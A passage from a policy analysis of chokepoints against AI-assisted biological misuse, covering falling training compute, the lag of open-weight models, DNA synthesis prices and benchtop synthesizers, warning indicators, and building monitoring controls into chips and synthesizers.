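For most people who might misuse a model, how soon someone publishes a capable one matters more than how quickly the computation needed to train it falls. If that computation falls threefold each year, a capability that first took 5 × 10²⁶ operations will take about a year and a half to fall below 10²⁶, but someone may publish an equivalent model within months. A weapon-maker would then have little reason to train one in secret. Verification at clusters might therefore still detect large training runs after it had stopped preventing access to the capability.

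The four-month figure describes general ability. The lag in biology may be different, because developers of open-weight models can remove hazardous material from the training data or may pay less attention to biology. Anthropic introduced stricter biological safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. If the four-month lag also applied to biology, people could have downloaded a comparable model without those safeguards by that autumn.

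The lag, unlike the cost of training, depends largely on what a few companies decide to publish. Governments could lengthen it by requiring biological tests before release and forbidding publication of models that fail. Every country with capable developers would have to do the same, and how quickly followers catch up suggests that the number of such developers could grow. Closed developers could also make their models harder to copy by limiting bulk collection of the models' answers.

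Distributed training could eventually leave inspectors with no single developer to visit or question. *Agora* describes a system in which each participant holds only one part of the model, so inspectors would have no complete set of weights to test unless the participants assembled one.

### Longer DNA from smaller machines

The price of DNA has fallen, but much more slowly than the computation needed to train an AI model. IFP reports that the first synthesis of the poliovirus genome, in 2002, cost $300,000, and that the genetic material would now cost less than $1,000. The cost has therefore halved roughly every three years. If the computation needed to train a model falls by a factor of three each year, it halves in under eight months. The comparison is rough because the older DNA figure may include more than materials.

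Buyers still have to go to a supplier when DNA gets cheaper, so falling prices don't weaken the chokepoint by themselves. But they reduce the supplier's profit on each order, which puts a company that pays for screening at a greater disadvantage against one that doesn't. The cost of screening is falling too. In the study of AI-assisted customer checks, the automated tasks cost about $0.20 per customer. IFP also proposes that researchers prove their legitimacy once and use the same credential with every supplier, which would spread the cost of each check across suppliers.

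The larger threat to the chokepoint is that laboratories will make long DNA themselves. A synthesizer adds one letter at a time, so errors accumulate. If each step succeeds with probability p, the share of flawless copies of an n-letter piece is pⁿ. When p is 99.5%, about 37% of 200-letter pieces are flawless, but only 0.7% of 1,000-letter pieces are. If p rises to 99.9%, about 37% of 1,000-letter pieces are flawless. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore make a machine useful for much longer DNA. Suppliers still have an advantage because they combine accurate methods with quality control that a small laboratory would find hard to reproduce.

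Most synthesizers make DNA chemically, but some newer ones use enzymes, as living cells do. In 2021 the French company DNA Script launched an enzymatic benchtop machine that made pieces of up to 60 nucleotides, far shorter than most genes. IFP expects benchtop machines to make longer sequences and become much more common, but it gives no dates or lengths, so nobody can check its forecast. Published figures on training compute allow a much better estimate of how long clusters will remain useful.

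Laboratories can also join short pieces of DNA into longer ones. IFP warns that screening only whole genes will become less effective as these techniques improve. Rules would then also have to cover suppliers of short pieces.

Screening, however, is becoming mandatory in more places. NSTM-6 will require new benchtop machines in federally funded American laboratories to block unscreened jobs, and the EU expects to adopt its own law in 2027. NTI wants Congress to extend verified screening to every American supplier, reseller and manufacturer of benchtop machines, including their sales to foreign customers. If these laws pass and governments enforce them, DNA suppliers could be a stronger chokepoint in 2030 than they are now. Clusters and frontier developers have no similar prospect of becoming stronger chokepoints, because the cost of training keeps falling regardless of the law.

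### Signs that a chokepoint is failing

Parties to an agreement could measure each of these trends regularly and change the rules when one passes an agreed point.

| Chokepoint | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters | The smallest training run that produces a model able to pass an agreed biological test | It becomes too small for inspectors to detect |
| Clusters | The largest run over the internet | It exceeds the reporting threshold, or comes within a factor of ten of the frontier |
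| Clusters | How much a model improves when it reasons for longer | A model trained below the threshold passes the biological test |
| Clusters | Advanced chips from factories outside the registry | One year's output is enough for a forbidden run |
| Developers | Biological ability of open-weight models | One matches the first closed model that needed special safeguards |
| DNA suppliers | The longest DNA that a benchtop machine makes reliably | It makes whole genes without authorisation from a screener |

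The right interval between reviews depends on the chokepoint. NTI reports that NSTM-6 calls for a review at least every four years and recommends that Congress require one every two years for its screening rules. Four years would be far too long for a limit on training compute. At a threefold reduction each year, the computation needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 81 between reviews.

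### Building controls in before sale

Manufacturers can prolong a chokepoint by adding controls before most of the equipment is in use. The potential gain is large for chips because they are produced so quickly. At the late-2025 rate, the five main designers ship about 4.5 million H100-equivalents every quarter. For each quarter that secure location reports or activity records are delayed, enough chips enter use without them for about 140 runs like the example.

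The work needs to begin well before an agreement. Scher and Thiergart list several projects that would take too long if left until later, including tamper-resistant processors to monitor chips, data centres that both sides trust, registers of existing chips, chips that can only run models for users, and better protection of model weights. These projects don't commit a government to accept inspections. They would give negotiators tested equipment to choose from, which would otherwise take years to develop.

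For chips already in use, Baker and colleagues think attached devices may be the best option, since they don't depend on the chips' own security. But inspectors can attach these devices only to chips they can find, and they might miss smuggled ones. The middle estimate is that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. If training became three times as efficient each year for three years, and the chips still worked, that many could carry out more than 100 separate training runs, each producing a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

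Old chips wear out and do less work with the same electricity than newer ones, but distributed training methods can extend their useful life. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind and Meta study these methods partly to reuse older hardware. Controls in new chips would therefore help most with detecting the largest future training runs, which need more chips than anyone is likely to have hidden, and much less with stopping someone from reproducing an older model.

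Benchtop synthesizers offer a better opportunity because few laboratories have one. IFP says that building in access controls, usage logs and screening now would be far easier than adding them to thousands of machines later. It also says that cryptographic methods could allow screening even on machines with no internet connection. But it found nobody working full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers, and fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security.

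DNA synthesizers already in laboratories will stay there unless their owners give them up. Some depend on cartridges or reagents that only the manufacturer sells, so the manufacturer could refuse to supply more until the owner installs screening software. This would not work if the machine runs on widely available chemicals or if another company begins to make compatible supplies, and it would not stop a government that builds its own synthesizers.
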